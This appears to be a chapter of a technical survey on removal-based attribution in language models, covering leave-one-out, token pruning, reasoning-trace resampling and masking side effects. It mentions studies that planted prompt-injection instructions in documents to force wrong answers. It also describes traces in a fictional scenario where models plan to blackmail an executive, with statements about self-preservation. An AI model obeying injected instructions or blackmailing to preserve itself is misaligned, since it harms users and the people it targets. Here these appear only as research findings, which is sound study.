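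### Several copies and two-part causes

A planted cause can have several parts, and the way they combine determines which kind of removal works. In the simplest case, where the output depends on nothing else:

| What the researchers plant | Remove one planted text and keep everything else | Keep one planted text and remove everything else |
|---|---|---|
| One text | Output disappears | Output appears |
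| Several texts, each enough alone | Output stays | Output appears |
| Several texts, all of them needed | Output disappears | Output does not appear |

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, tested cases in which the cause of an output appears several times in the text. They took documents averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words, depending on the dataset, and inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in each. The instruction was to give a particular wrong answer to the user's question. They divided each document into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. The model was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters.

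With leave-one-out, only 17% to 21% of the named passages contained any part of an instruction. Scoring each passage alone, with the rest of the document removed, raised this to between 94% and 98%. Sampled Shapley values reached 68% to 79%, and ContextCite reached 72% to 90%.

A 100-word passage is about 130 tokens, which is usually long enough to contain the whole instruction. Leave-one-out failed because removing one copy of the instruction left the other four in place. A larger window would hardly have helped, since five copies at random positions span two thirds of a document on average.

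Leave-one-out can also fail when several texts support the same answer without being identical. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added five texts supporting the same wrong answer to a searchable database, and the model received the 50 texts that best matched the question. Leave-one-out was right for 24% to 34% of the texts it named, compared with 75% to 87% for scoring each text alone.

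Scoring each text alone has the opposite weakness, because it misses texts that only work together. Wang and colleagues also planted a pair of this kind. One text gave Bob's favourite phrase, and the other told the model to answer with that phrase. Scoring each text alone found 14% of the planted texts. TracLLM, which combines several kinds of score and searches from large groups of texts down to small ones, found 95%. Wang and colleagues did not report leave-one-out results for this case, where the method should do well, or for a single copy of the instruction. Those two comparisons would have shown more directly that redundancy caused leave-one-out to fail.

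TracLLM's scores, like Shapley values, don't show how the planted texts combine. TracLLM found 96% of the relevant passages both when the prompt contained three copies of one statement and when it contained three different statements that each supplied part of the answer.

### The same plant in sentences, passages and paragraphs

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the text unit while using TracLLM to look for malicious instructions. The attack succeeded 77% of the time before they removed the five units TracLLM identified.

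| Unit | Named units that were correct | Planted units found | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 72% | 54% | 1% |
| 100-word passage | 84% | 70% | 4% |
| Paragraph | 57% | 99% | 1% |

Paragraphs look least accurate in the second column mostly because the method always names five units. Judging from the figures, the instructions fell in only about three paragraphs per document, so at least two of the five named paragraphs had to be wrong. Documents contained between six and seven planted sentences on average, so naming five sentences could find at most about three quarters of them.

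Given these limits, TracLLM found nearly every planted paragraph it could, but it made more mistakes with passages and the most with sentences. Some of the difference is due to chance, because a document has fewer paragraphs than sentences, so a random guess at a paragraph is more likely to be right. Finding the right paragraph also locates the instruction less precisely than finding the right sentence. Removing the sentences TracLLM named stopped almost every attack, even though nearly half of the planted sentences remained. Some of those may have been fragments that no longer worked as instructions.

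This experiment comes close to testing window size with a known answer, but it compares only three sizes, and two of them follow the structure of the document. It also tests a search method that scores groups of units together, so it does not show how well removing one unit at a time would have worked.

### Copies that were already there

Experiments with planted copies show the effect redundancy can have, but the repetition in real documents might matter less. Yuan and colleagues tested this by covering existing copies of facts in long documents with grey boxes. Each model received six pages, including the page that the benchmark marked as the source and any page with a copy. For a text-only model, they replaced the covered lines with a placeholder.

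When Yuan and colleagues covered only the marked source, 76% to 94% of the answers a model had originally gotten right stayed correct. That fell to 20% to 53% when they covered every copy they had identified. Across the four models, 41% to 56% of these answers stayed correct in the first test but not in the second.

On the text-only model, ContextCite gave the marked source about a third of the score when the prompt contained a copy that it gave when the fact was stated only once, and the source's average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally would. The linear fit in the meeting example split the credit the same way.

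Each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers with copies, and the researchers chose inputs that contained copies. Covering the text also did not always hide the fact, which was sometimes still visible in a figure or logo. This particularly affected GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent of the four models, and would make the effect of redundancy look smaller than it was.

Covering more copies also means covering more of the page, so the larger effect could have come from the amount of text removed. Yuan and colleagues tested this on three of the models, using software that finds copies. Covering those copies along with the marked source lowered the share of answers that stayed correct from 76–86% to 32–38%. Covering the marked source and an equal amount of unrelated text changed the share by less than five percentage points.

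## Removing small pieces from prompts and reasoning traces

Researchers can count how often removing a small piece of text changes the output even when nobody has planted a cause in the text. Small removals usually don't change the output, whether they are made in ordinary prompts or in the reasoning that models write before they answer. But the studies differ in what they delete, what they leave in place and what they count as a change, and these choices affect the result as much as the size of the piece does.

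### Pruning a prompt one token at a time

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) mainly studied machine-generated prompts that look like gibberish but make a model produce a chosen text. For comparison, they also pruned ordinary prompts, which were Wikipedia passages averaging 39 tokens. Pythia-6.9B continued each passage with about eight more tokens. They tried deleting each token in turn, accepted one of the deletions that left the continuation exactly the same, and repeated this on the shortened prompt until every further deletion changed the continuation.

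On average, pruning could delete 23.8 tokens, or 61% of the prompt. Five other models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", which the model continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". Pruning removed "the Government for", and the continuation stayed the same.

The last token was by far the hardest to delete, probably because the continuation has to follow directly from it. Removing a window that includes the end of a prompt may therefore have a large effect regardless of the window's content, as removing ". She lives in" would in the earlier example about Mia.

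The 61% refers to tokens that can all be removed together. The share that could be removed individually may be higher or lower. In the meeting example, deleting any one of the three pieces leaves the answer at Tuesday, but pruning could delete only the old email and one statement of the day, because the other statement would then be necessary. The individual share could also be lower, since a closing bracket may be removable only after the opening one has been removed. For single removals, the study shows that more than 99.5% of the prompts had at least one token whose deletion changed nothing.

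Pruning also selects for harmless deletions, and arbitrary deletions do much more damage. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting a random half of the words cut average accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 33.7% to 3.0%. Scores for answering questions about long documents barely moved, but they were already below 0.15 out of 1, so they had little room to fall.

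The pruned tokens were scattered, which is the most important difference for someone choosing a window size. A contiguous window of 24 tokens would usually contain some of the 15 or so tokens that the pruned prompt still needs, so the study doesn't imply that removing such a window would have no effect.

Checking whether the continuation changes is also a coarse measure. The model always chose the most probable next token, so a removal could lower a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing the text, as long as no other token became more probable. That drop is a removal effect of 0.81 on the log scale.

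### Deleting every article or comma

Pruning most typically removed common function words and punctuation marks from ordinary prompts. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) instead deleted all such tokens at once in tests on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k hides a few facts in up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. The table shows the range of score changes across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which originally scored between 36% and 43%.

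| Deleted throughout the text | Change on MMLU (percentage points) | Change on BABILong-4k (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles ("a", "an", "the") | −0.6 to −1.5 | +0.1 to −3.4 |
| Punctuation | −0.7 to −1.4 | −2.9 to −5.1 |
| Stop words (common function words) | −3.0 to −6.5 | −4.0 to −8.6 |
| Stop words and punctuation | −4.0 to −7.9 | −4.4 to −9.8 |
| Only the stop words and punctuation that GPT-4o judged safe to delete | −1.6 to −3.1 | −2.8 to −6.1 |

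The only score that didn't fall was that of Llama 3 8B on BABILong-4k without articles, which rose by 0.1 points.

These losses are compatible with the pruning result. A text of 4,000 tokens probably contains a couple of hundred articles, so deleting them all removes many words at once, and the small effects add up. Deleting every stop word also removes a few words that matter. Lists of stop words often include "not", and deleting it can reverse the meaning of a question. GPT-4o's more selective deletions should have avoided most such cases, but they also lowered every score.

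Zhang and colleagues chose one word at a time and deleted every occurrence of it from 500 questions with short contexts and 500 with long ones. Deleting every "the" made almost no difference, but deleting every "a" lowered performance. Deleting the same word generally lowered performance more in long contexts.

Both groups suggest that models may use minor tokens to store information about the surrounding text. Razzhigaev and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from its internal representation of a single token. Reconstruction worked best from determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives. But this shows only that the information is present at those tokens. Scores might also fall because text without articles or commas is unlike the text the models learned from.

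Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how often the output changes, because answers that become correct offset some of those that become wrong. A score can fall by one point even when more than 1% of the answers have changed.

### A notice in three clauses

A clause is a more natural unit than a token, but its effect can still be too small to detect. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* (2026), a blog post, tests a three-clause notice telling the model that it is being evaluated, that safety researchers will review its response, and that they will compare the response with its behaviour in deployment. It reports how often six models refused requests with no notice, with each clause alone, and with all three, using 297 prompts per condition. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with AI, so the result deserves more caution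 than the others here.

The complete notice made Qwen3 refuse 5.4 percentage points more often and Claude Opus 4.7 refuse 6.7 points less often. The other four models showed no clear change. After correction for multiple tests, no single clause had a significant effect on any model.

The author added each clause by itself to a prompt that had none, instead of removing clauses from the complete notice. For both Opus and Qwen3, the separate effects added up to about the effect of the complete notice, as we would expect if each clause made a small, separate contribution. If the clauses were redundant, so that any one was enough, each would have produced the full effect by itself, and the three effects for Opus would have added up to about −20 points.

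If every clause contributed equally, each would change Opus's refusal rate by about 2.2 points and Qwen3's by 1.8, which are effects too small for the experiment to detect. For GPT-5.5, the estimated effect of the whole notice was exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −6 to +6 points.

The author also points out that failing to rule out a simple sum doesn't prove that the effects add up. The experiment didn't test directly for redundancy by removing one clause at a time from the complete notice.

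### Leaving one step out of a reasoning trace

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace becomes part of the model's input, so researchers can delete pieces of it just as they delete pieces of a prompt.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) split reasoning traces into steps at paragraph breaks and before sentences starting with words such as "So" or "Wait", and merged any step shorter than 12 words into the one before it. They then deleted one step at a time from traces that had led to a correct answer, and counted a step as critical if deleting it made the answer wrong.

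| Model | Critical steps on GSM8K | Critical steps on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 698 (0.0%) | 62 of 743 (8.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 38 of 1,240 (3.1%) | 3 of 2,604 (0.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11 of 248 (4.4%) | 7 of 1,416 (0.5%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 76 of 856 (8.9%) | 8 of 3,744 (0.2%) |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that more than 90% of steps are individually dispensable. That is correct, but the test makes this outcome likely because deleting one step leaves all the later ones in place, and those often contain the answer. In another of their experiments, the last 5% of a QwQ-32B trace was always enough to recover the answer.

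Three of the four models had a smaller share of critical steps on the harder benchmark. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to longer traces, in which each step contributes proportionally less. Length can't fully explain the difference for Qwen3, though, because its MATH-500 traces were less than four times as long as its GSM8K traces, while its share of critical steps was about 40 times smaller. The longer traces may also contain more repetition.

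The main experiment cut reasoning traces off early and made the model answer immediately. On average, between 61% and 93% of a trace's steps could be removed from the end, depending on the model and benchmark. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. This may be only weak evidence that the first step matters, because the shortest trace counted had one step, so a model that could answer without any written reasoning would get the same result.

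Cutting a trace short also can't show which of the remaining steps matter. One 45-step trace gave the correct answer only when complete, which the paper takes to mean that every step contributed. But the result would be the same if only the last step were essential.

### Sentences, numbered steps and paragraphs

In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) looked for the smallest part of a trace that still gives the model's original answer. Trying every combination of steps is infeasible, so they repeatedly deleted the step whose removal seemed to do the least harm, as long as the answer stayed the same. They tested four models, including GPT-5, on six benchmarks and could remove 46% of the steps on average.

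They also repeated the analysis with three ways of dividing the same kind of text:

| Unit | Average units per trace | Share removed | Traces that kept their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 5.1 | 33% | 90% |
| Numbered step | 9.7 | 46% | 88% |
| Sentence | 12.8 | 51% | 86% |

The measured redundancy rises by half when the unit of removal changes from paragraphs to sentences, although the reasoning is no more repetitive. A paragraph with one necessary sentence has to stay whole, whereas removing text by the sentence lets the other sentences go. Smaller units therefore show more redundancy almost by definition, but how much more depends on how the models write. Anyone who reports that a given percentage of a trace is redundant needs to state the unit.

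We would expect the figures in the last column to be 100%, because the procedure permits a deletion only if the answer stays the same. The paper doesn't explain why they are lower. Answers changed slightly more often with smaller units, so some of the extra text removed did affect the answer.

One of the paper's examples shows why removing a single step may not change the answer. The problem is to find the sum of the squares of two numbers that have a sum of 10 and a product of 21. In the trace, the model uses an identity to get 58, then finds that the numbers are 3 and 7 and checks that 9 + 49 = 58. Deleting either the line that first reaches 58 or the check would probably not change the answer, because 58 would still appear in the other.

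Chowdhury and Manocha tested how much such interactions matter by comparing three ways of choosing which steps to delete. The figures are averages over four benchmarks.

| Share of steps deleted | Random steps | Steps with the lowest leave-one-out scores | Steps chosen again after every deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% kept their answer | 77% | 84% |
| 50% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Leave-one-out scores are useful, since deleting the lowest-scoring steps did much less damage than deleting random ones. But they miss redundancy, which can be avoided by rescoring the remaining steps before choosing each deletion, because a step's score rises once its duplicate is gone. That probably explains part of the gap between the last two columns. The rest may come from checking the answer along the way, which would prevent some mistakes by itself.

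They also report that the three highest-scoring steps accounted for 65% of the total positive leave-one-out score, compared with about 30% if all steps had scored the same. The scores are therefore uneven, but they could all still be tiny, because the shares add up to 100% whatever the size of the scores.

In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) prune reasoning traces one token at a time. They delete the token whose removal leaves the model's likelihood highest, score every remaining token again, and repeat. Pruning a 200-token trace completely takes about 20,000 scorings, compared with 200 for leave-one-out.

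In 1,000 solutions to GSM8K problems, pruning removed pronouns and other referring words early, and equations and mathematical symbols last. It also tended to remove arithmetic in words, such as "twice as many", before arithmetic in symbols. A weaker model scored higher when trained on these shortened traces than on traces of equal length from other pruning methods, so the order of deletion contains information about what is useful.

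In most of the experiments, the likelihood covered the remaining reasoning as well as the answer, so the ranking doesn't only reflect effects on the answer. A token could also survive because it made the next line easier to predict. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür used the likelihood of the answer alone, symbols still survived longest, but the differences between token types were smaller.

### When the model writes the missing content again

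The experiments on traces so far either keep the later steps or make the model answer immediately. Another option is to delete a sentence and everything after it, then let the model continue. This removes later copies of the sentence's content, but the model can restore that content. If the model proposed converting a number to base 2 in the deleted sentence, it may do so again two sentences later. The answer would then stay the same, even if it depended on that idea.

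Similarly, Zhang and colleagues observed that models often fill gaps in incomplete sentences in prompts with content of their own. When half the words were missing at random, the hallucination rate on short questions rose from 18% to 53%. In those cases, the model filled the gaps with something false. If the missing words are easy to guess, the model may restore them correctly, and removing them will appear to have no effect.

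Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, deal with this by examining what the model writes instead. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten hard maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, or 29 tokens per sentence. For each sentence, the procedure is:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and record the answers.
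2. Keep the trace up to just before the sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and record the answers again.
3. From the second set, discard any run whose first new sentence means much the same as the original one.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distributions match and grows as they differ. If p(a) is the share of runs giving answer a after a different sentence, and q(a) is the share after the original sentence, the importance of the sentence is

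Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), over every answer a

For example, if 80% of runs reach the correct answer with the original sentence and 50% do with a different one, and all the other runs give the same wrong answer, the original sentence's importance is 0.22.

Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence by this measure. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations appeared to matter most. The two methods measure different effects. A model that must answer immediately needs the number a calculation supplies, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable. If the calculation is removed, the model will often redo it, whereas replacing the plan can lead to a different solution.

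Step 3 checks only the first new sentence, so the removed content can still return later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resamples each time the content reappears. The paper defines the content's resilience as the number of attempts needed to keep it out of the trace, and measures importance using only runs in which it never returns.

They applied this to four models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an executive, using 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail. With the original measure, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When the removed content had to stay out, sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more than the others. The original measure had apparently hidden their influence because the models could write the plans again after they were removed. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one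 to four attempts at removal and had almost no effect, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

The stricter measure may exaggerate that influence, though. A model that is going to blackmail someone will usually mention the plan, so keeping only runs that never mention it favours those that would have ended differently anyway. The comparison shows that the original measure missed something, but the size of the corrected effect is less certain.

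A replacement may also have little effect if the model would not have written it itself. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences intended to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next part of the trace in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences sampled from the same model at the same point. The difference in the final outcome was larger, with handwritten sentences barely changing the blackmail rate and sampled ones eliminating blackmail in some cases. In slides for a talk on this work, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) explain that the model ignores or overwrites text that seems foreign or irrelevant to it.

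Finally, removed text can still influence the answer through what the model has already written. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of the trace and let the model continue. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with a gradual increase. Someone who removed the hint but kept the full reasoning could wrongly conclude that the hint had hardly mattered. Removing single sentences of the reasoning could also be misleading, because no one sentence accounted for the bias.

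Resampling takes a lot of compute. With 100 runs per sentence, an average trace in the maths experiment needs about 14,400 new continuations. Resampling also applies most naturally to text that the model wrote, because a user can sample a different next sentence for a reasoning trace but has no comparable set of alternatives for a contract or email in the prompt.

### Four readings of a null result

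If removing a small piece changes nothing, there are four main explanations, and each predicts something different in a further test.

| Reading | Why the output stayed the same | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | The output doesn't depend on the piece | Run the three tests below, all of which should also show no effect |
| Redundancy | Other text, or the model's training, supplies the same content | Remove the suspected copies together, or test the piece with the copies absent |
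| Recovery | The model wrote the content again before it answered | Look for the content in the new output, and resample until it stays out |
| Too little data | The effect is smaller than the test can detect | Measure probabilities instead of final answers, collect more runs, or remove several pieces at once |

Irrelevance is the hardest explanation to establish because it requires ruling out the other three. Even then, a user can conclude only that any effect is probably below a certain size. The notice about evaluation had no detectable effect on GPT-5.5, either as a whole or clause by clause, so irrelevance is a reasonable explanation, although the data are consistent with an effect of up to six points. On Opus, the individual clauses also had no detectable effect, but the whole notice did. Irrelevance can't explain that result, and small separate contributions fit it better than redundancy.

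Deleting a piece can have no effect for more than one reason at once. In the algebra example, deleting the line that first reaches 58 leaves a copy of the number in the check. If the user deletes the check as well, the model may redo the sum. A user who tests only for redundancy would then see no effect again and might wrongly conclude that the line was irrelevant.

Removing a larger window of text can help when effects are small or the content is repeated nearby, but it won't stop a model from working out the missing content again.

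## What else changes when a large piece is removed

A removal effect reflects every difference between the original prompt and the shortened one. Suppose a user deletes 300 tokens from a 2,000-token prompt containing a contract, a question and a request to answer in one word. The model loses the information in those tokens, but the deletion also shortens the prompt and moves the later text to new positions. It may break a sentence, leave a name undefined or remove the request for a short answer. These side effects change the score too, and most of them grow with the size of the window. A large window can therefore have a large effect even if the response didn't depend on its content. This problem is separate from any cancellation inside the window.

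### Broken sentences and missing instructions

A window that starts or ends in the middle of a sentence leaves a fragment. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient with "intense pain in the neck", where deleting only "in" or only "neck" breaks the grammar. Deleting a contiguous window creates at most one bad join, whether the window is 10 tokens long or 500, because it has only two ends. But a longer window is more likely to contain the only introduction of a person, or the definition of a term, that later text relies on.

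Small removals can also produce unnatural text, such as when only "Palm" is altered in the earlier Palm Coast example. Replacing the whole name with "Seattle" but leaving "Florida" still gives a city that doesn't exist. Miglani and colleagues point out that a model may read "spending" as two tokens, "sp" and "ending", so removing a one-token window can leave part of a word behind.

If the removed text includes a request for a one-word answer, the model may write "The meeting is on Tuesday" instead of "Tuesday". The original response becomes much less probable, although the model would still give the same day. Removing headings, option labels or the separators between documents can have a similar effect. Generating a new response and comparing its meaning with the original's would avoid mistaking a change in format for a change in the answer.

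A large deletion can change the task. If it removes the question, the model may continue the contract or summarise it instead of answering, and the removal effect then shows only that an answer is unlikely without a question. LLM Analyzer, software built by Cheng and colleagues, lets users keep a question and its answer options fixed while they vary the rest of the prompt.

### A shorter prompt

Deleting text can help a model simply by shortening the prompt. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put unrelated essays between the information in a problem and the question about it. Accuracy fell even when the models could still recite the information word for word. Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school maths dropped from 71% to 36% with about 26,000 tokens in between. When the model first copied out the relevant information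 and solved the problem from the copy, it was right 67% of the time.

Deleting those essays would therefore have produced a large negative removal effect, which a user could mistake for evidence that the essays contradicted the answer. Larger models of the time were less sensitive. GPT-4o's score fell by 7 percentage points on the same kind of problem with 30,000 tokens of blank space.

### Masking text in place

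Software can also mask a window, which leaves the text where it is but stops the model from reading it. A language model numbers its tokens by position and uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier ones. If the user deletes tokens 101 to 400 and closes the gap, the next token becomes number 101. If the user masks them instead, the next token is still number 401, and the model has nothing to read between positions 100 and 401.

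Masking in place seems to be the cleaner test because nothing else moves. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, shows that it can do serious damage. Each prompt in the study contains one sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth, and ends by asking for the code. Liu compared four versions:

- the sentence and the question alone
- the same text with neutral filler around the sentence, consisting of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence
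- the same filler at the same positions, but masked
- filler made of other codes in the same format

The masked version kept the first few tokens visible because models tend to direct spare attention to them, and hiding them could have caused a separate problem.

In prompts of 32,000 tokens, the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of 0.96 to 0.99 with neutral filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with the same filler masked. The filler had nothing to do with the code, so removing it should have almost no effect. When the filler was random numbers, deleting it and closing the gap changed the median log-probability of the right code by only 0.004. Masking the numbers in place lowered it by about 1.2, which made the right code about a third as probable. A user who masked in place could wrongly conclude that the random numbers were important evidence.

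Liu attributes the damage to long jumps in position numbers, which don't occur in the model's training. The distance between the code and the question can't explain the damage alone, because it is the same when the filler is visible. Liu doesn't test the position-jump explanation directly, for instance by training a model on prompts with such jumps.

A second experiment isolates the effect of position numbering more clearly. For the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, Liu deleted the filler and raised the position numbers of all later text by the same amount, so the model read the same tokens as in the short prompt but with different position numbers. A check on a Llama model confirmed that this was equivalent to masking the filler. With a jump of 30,000, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 percentage points of accuracy.

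The size of the effect varies between models. On the retrieval task, masking cost Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, only 0.1 to 0.4 in log-probability.

Du and colleagues had earlier masked filler in the same way. Their two models lost between 8 and 50 points on four tasks with 30,000 masked tokens, from which Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts performance. Liu's results with visible filler make this explanation unlikely for retrieval. The question is still open for reasoning, because Liu didn't test visible neutral filler on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler and, at that length, 57.5% with visible filler and 53.9% with masked filler.

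These experiments mask far more text than most explanations would. The shortest masked stretch that Du and colleagues report was 3,750 tokens, and masking it lowered scores by 2 to 11 points. Masking 50 or 500 tokens leaves a much smaller jump and may do little harm. All the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, so larger current models may also respond differently.

### From nonsense questions to unnatural inputs

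Unnatural inputs can raise the score instead of lowering it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This reduced one question, about what Tesla had spent Astor's money on, to the single word "did". The model gave the same correct answer from the accompanying passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

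The shortened questions averaged just over two words across the dataset. People scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 32 on the shortened ones.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because nobody had trained the models to be unsure about nonsense. In another example, a passage says where two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. Deleting "Broncos" makes the question impossible to answer, but the model's confidence hardly changes. A removal effect near zero can therefore mean that the model responds the same way to a question that no longer makes sense.

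These models were small and specialised, and the search was for deletions that left the answer unchanged. The result shows that such inputs exist, but not how often an arbitrary deletion would produce one.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that unnatural inputs make explanations misleading. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. If the input is unlike anything in training, the output may depend instead on arbitrary factors such as the random numbers used to initialise the model. Hase and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text, creates an input the classifier has never seen, yet every explanation depends on the classifier's output for that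 input.

This differs from the older complaint that a drop in the score could come from either lost information or distribution shift. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a single trained model, replacing the text clearly caused the drop. The problem is how people interpret the drop.

One proposed remedy is to also train the model on incomplete texts that keep between 5% and 50% of their tokens. In tests, this lowered average accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points. On yes/no questions about passages, removing tokens chosen by random search reduced the model's confidence by 56 points before the extra training and by 32 points after it. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from how the model handled incomplete text. But the extra training creates a different model, which may have learned to use other clues, and it isn't practical for someone explaining a commercial model.

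In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) questioned whether the concern matters when a single word is removed. Deleting one token lowered the accuracy of three text classifiers by 1 to 5 points, whereas deleting about half the tokens lowered it by 16 to 26. The larger drop includes the effect of lost information as well as side effects. The deletions were also scattered, which creates many more broken joins than removing a contiguous window of the same total length.

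### Later tests on a generative model

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses Gemma-2b, a model that predicts the next token, to measure how unusual altered film reviews are. A text counts as unusual if Gemma-2b assigns it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews. Explanation methods determined which 10% to 50% of the tokens to replace, and the ranges below cover three of these methods.

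| Replacement | Unusual to the instruction-tuned model | Unusual to a version fine-tuned on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the tokens | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Insert a token meaning "unknown word" | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Insert a mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Hide the tokens from attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Insert fluent text from another model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning on one task reduces a model's general knowledge of language. The fine-tuned version's low figures may therefore mean that it is worse at recognising unusual text, rather than that it handles broken text well.

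The results for the instruction-tuned model conflict with earlier advice. Hase and colleagues recommended using mask tokens or hiding text from attention, because these caused the smallest drops in accuracy in BERT and RoBERTa. Those models are trained to fill in masked words, so mask tokens are a normal part of their input, but not of the input to a model like Gemma. Advice about replacements for one type of model may therefore not apply to another.

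### What each replacement measures

The removal effect measures different things depending on what replaces the removed text. The last column is partly inference, because most of the studies replaced scattered tokens in short texts and did not vary the length of a contiguous window.

| What the user does | Question the score answers | Likely side effects as the window grows |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the text and closes the gap | How would the model respond to a prompt without this text? | The prompt gets shorter and more references lose their source, but there is still only one join |
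| Masks the text in place | How would it respond if it could not read this text? | The jump in position numbers gets longer |
| Inserts mask tokens | How would it respond to visible signs of missing text? | A longer run of symbols that may be rare in training |
| Inserts neutral filler | What does this text add compared with irrelevant text of the same length? | Length and positions stay the same, but more irrelevant text interrupts the prompt |
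| Inserts text written by a model | What does this text add compared with something likely to appear there? | The surrounding text constrains the replacement less, so the model invents more |
| Inserts a chosen fluent alternative | How would it respond if this fact were different? | More facts change at once, and some may contradict the rest of the prompt |

Mask tokens can hurt performance even in models that use them routinely, such as diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked positions. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that extra mask tokens made one such model worse at using its context, and that the damage generally increased with the number of irrelevant examples in the prompt.

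Neutral filler needs testing too, because even meaningless text can lower a model's accuracy. In Liu's MMLU test at 4,096 tokens, filling the space with blanks lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it to 57.5%.

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) selects a random 30% of the tokens and replaces them with predictions from the language model RoBERTa. If this makes the explained model's original next token less probable, the method raises the importance scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the rest. It repeats these steps until the original token remains among the explained model's top three predictions when the 70% of tokens ranked least important are replaced.

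The method generally did better than seven others on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. But realistic wording may not explain its success. Random words from the vocabulary scored higher than RoBERTa's predictions on one measure of faithfulness for all six models, and on the other measure for four. The clearest advantage of RoBERTa's predictions was speed, with an average of 108 to 364 rounds per explanation, compared with more than 3,000 for random words. The prompts averaged 50 tokens or fewer, so the study provides little evidence about replacing a long passage.

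LLM Analyzer, which can delete or replace text, uses a sentence's grammar to decide which words have to go together. In a test, 97.2% of the shortened sentences had no new grammatical errors. The test covered single sentences, so it would not detect when removing text from one sentence left a pronoun in another without its referent.

To replace text, the user supplies an alternative or chooses one that a language model suggests. In one example, GPT-3.5 recommended a drug for a patient who was 22 weeks pregnant. The drug is unsuitable late in pregnancy, and changing 22 weeks to 38 usually, but not always, changed the recommendation. This replacement tested whether the model responded correctly to the number, while deleting the phrase would have shown whether the recommendation depended on stating the stage of pregnancy.

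Another option is to disturb the text without removing it. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, and limits the noise so that the model's top prediction stays the same. This avoids broken grammar and shifted positions, but it measures how sensitive the response is to a small disturbance, which may differ from the effect of removing the text.

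### When the replacement has content of its own

Realistic replacements avoid some side effects, but they also add content, which can make the score misleading. Pham and colleagues tested a method that replaces a word with the most likely candidates and averages the results. In a sentence about hot air balloons, the replacement model gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so it nearly always puts the same word back. The score is therefore close to zero however much the classifier relies on "hot", and it stayed close to zero when they randomised the classifier's final layer.

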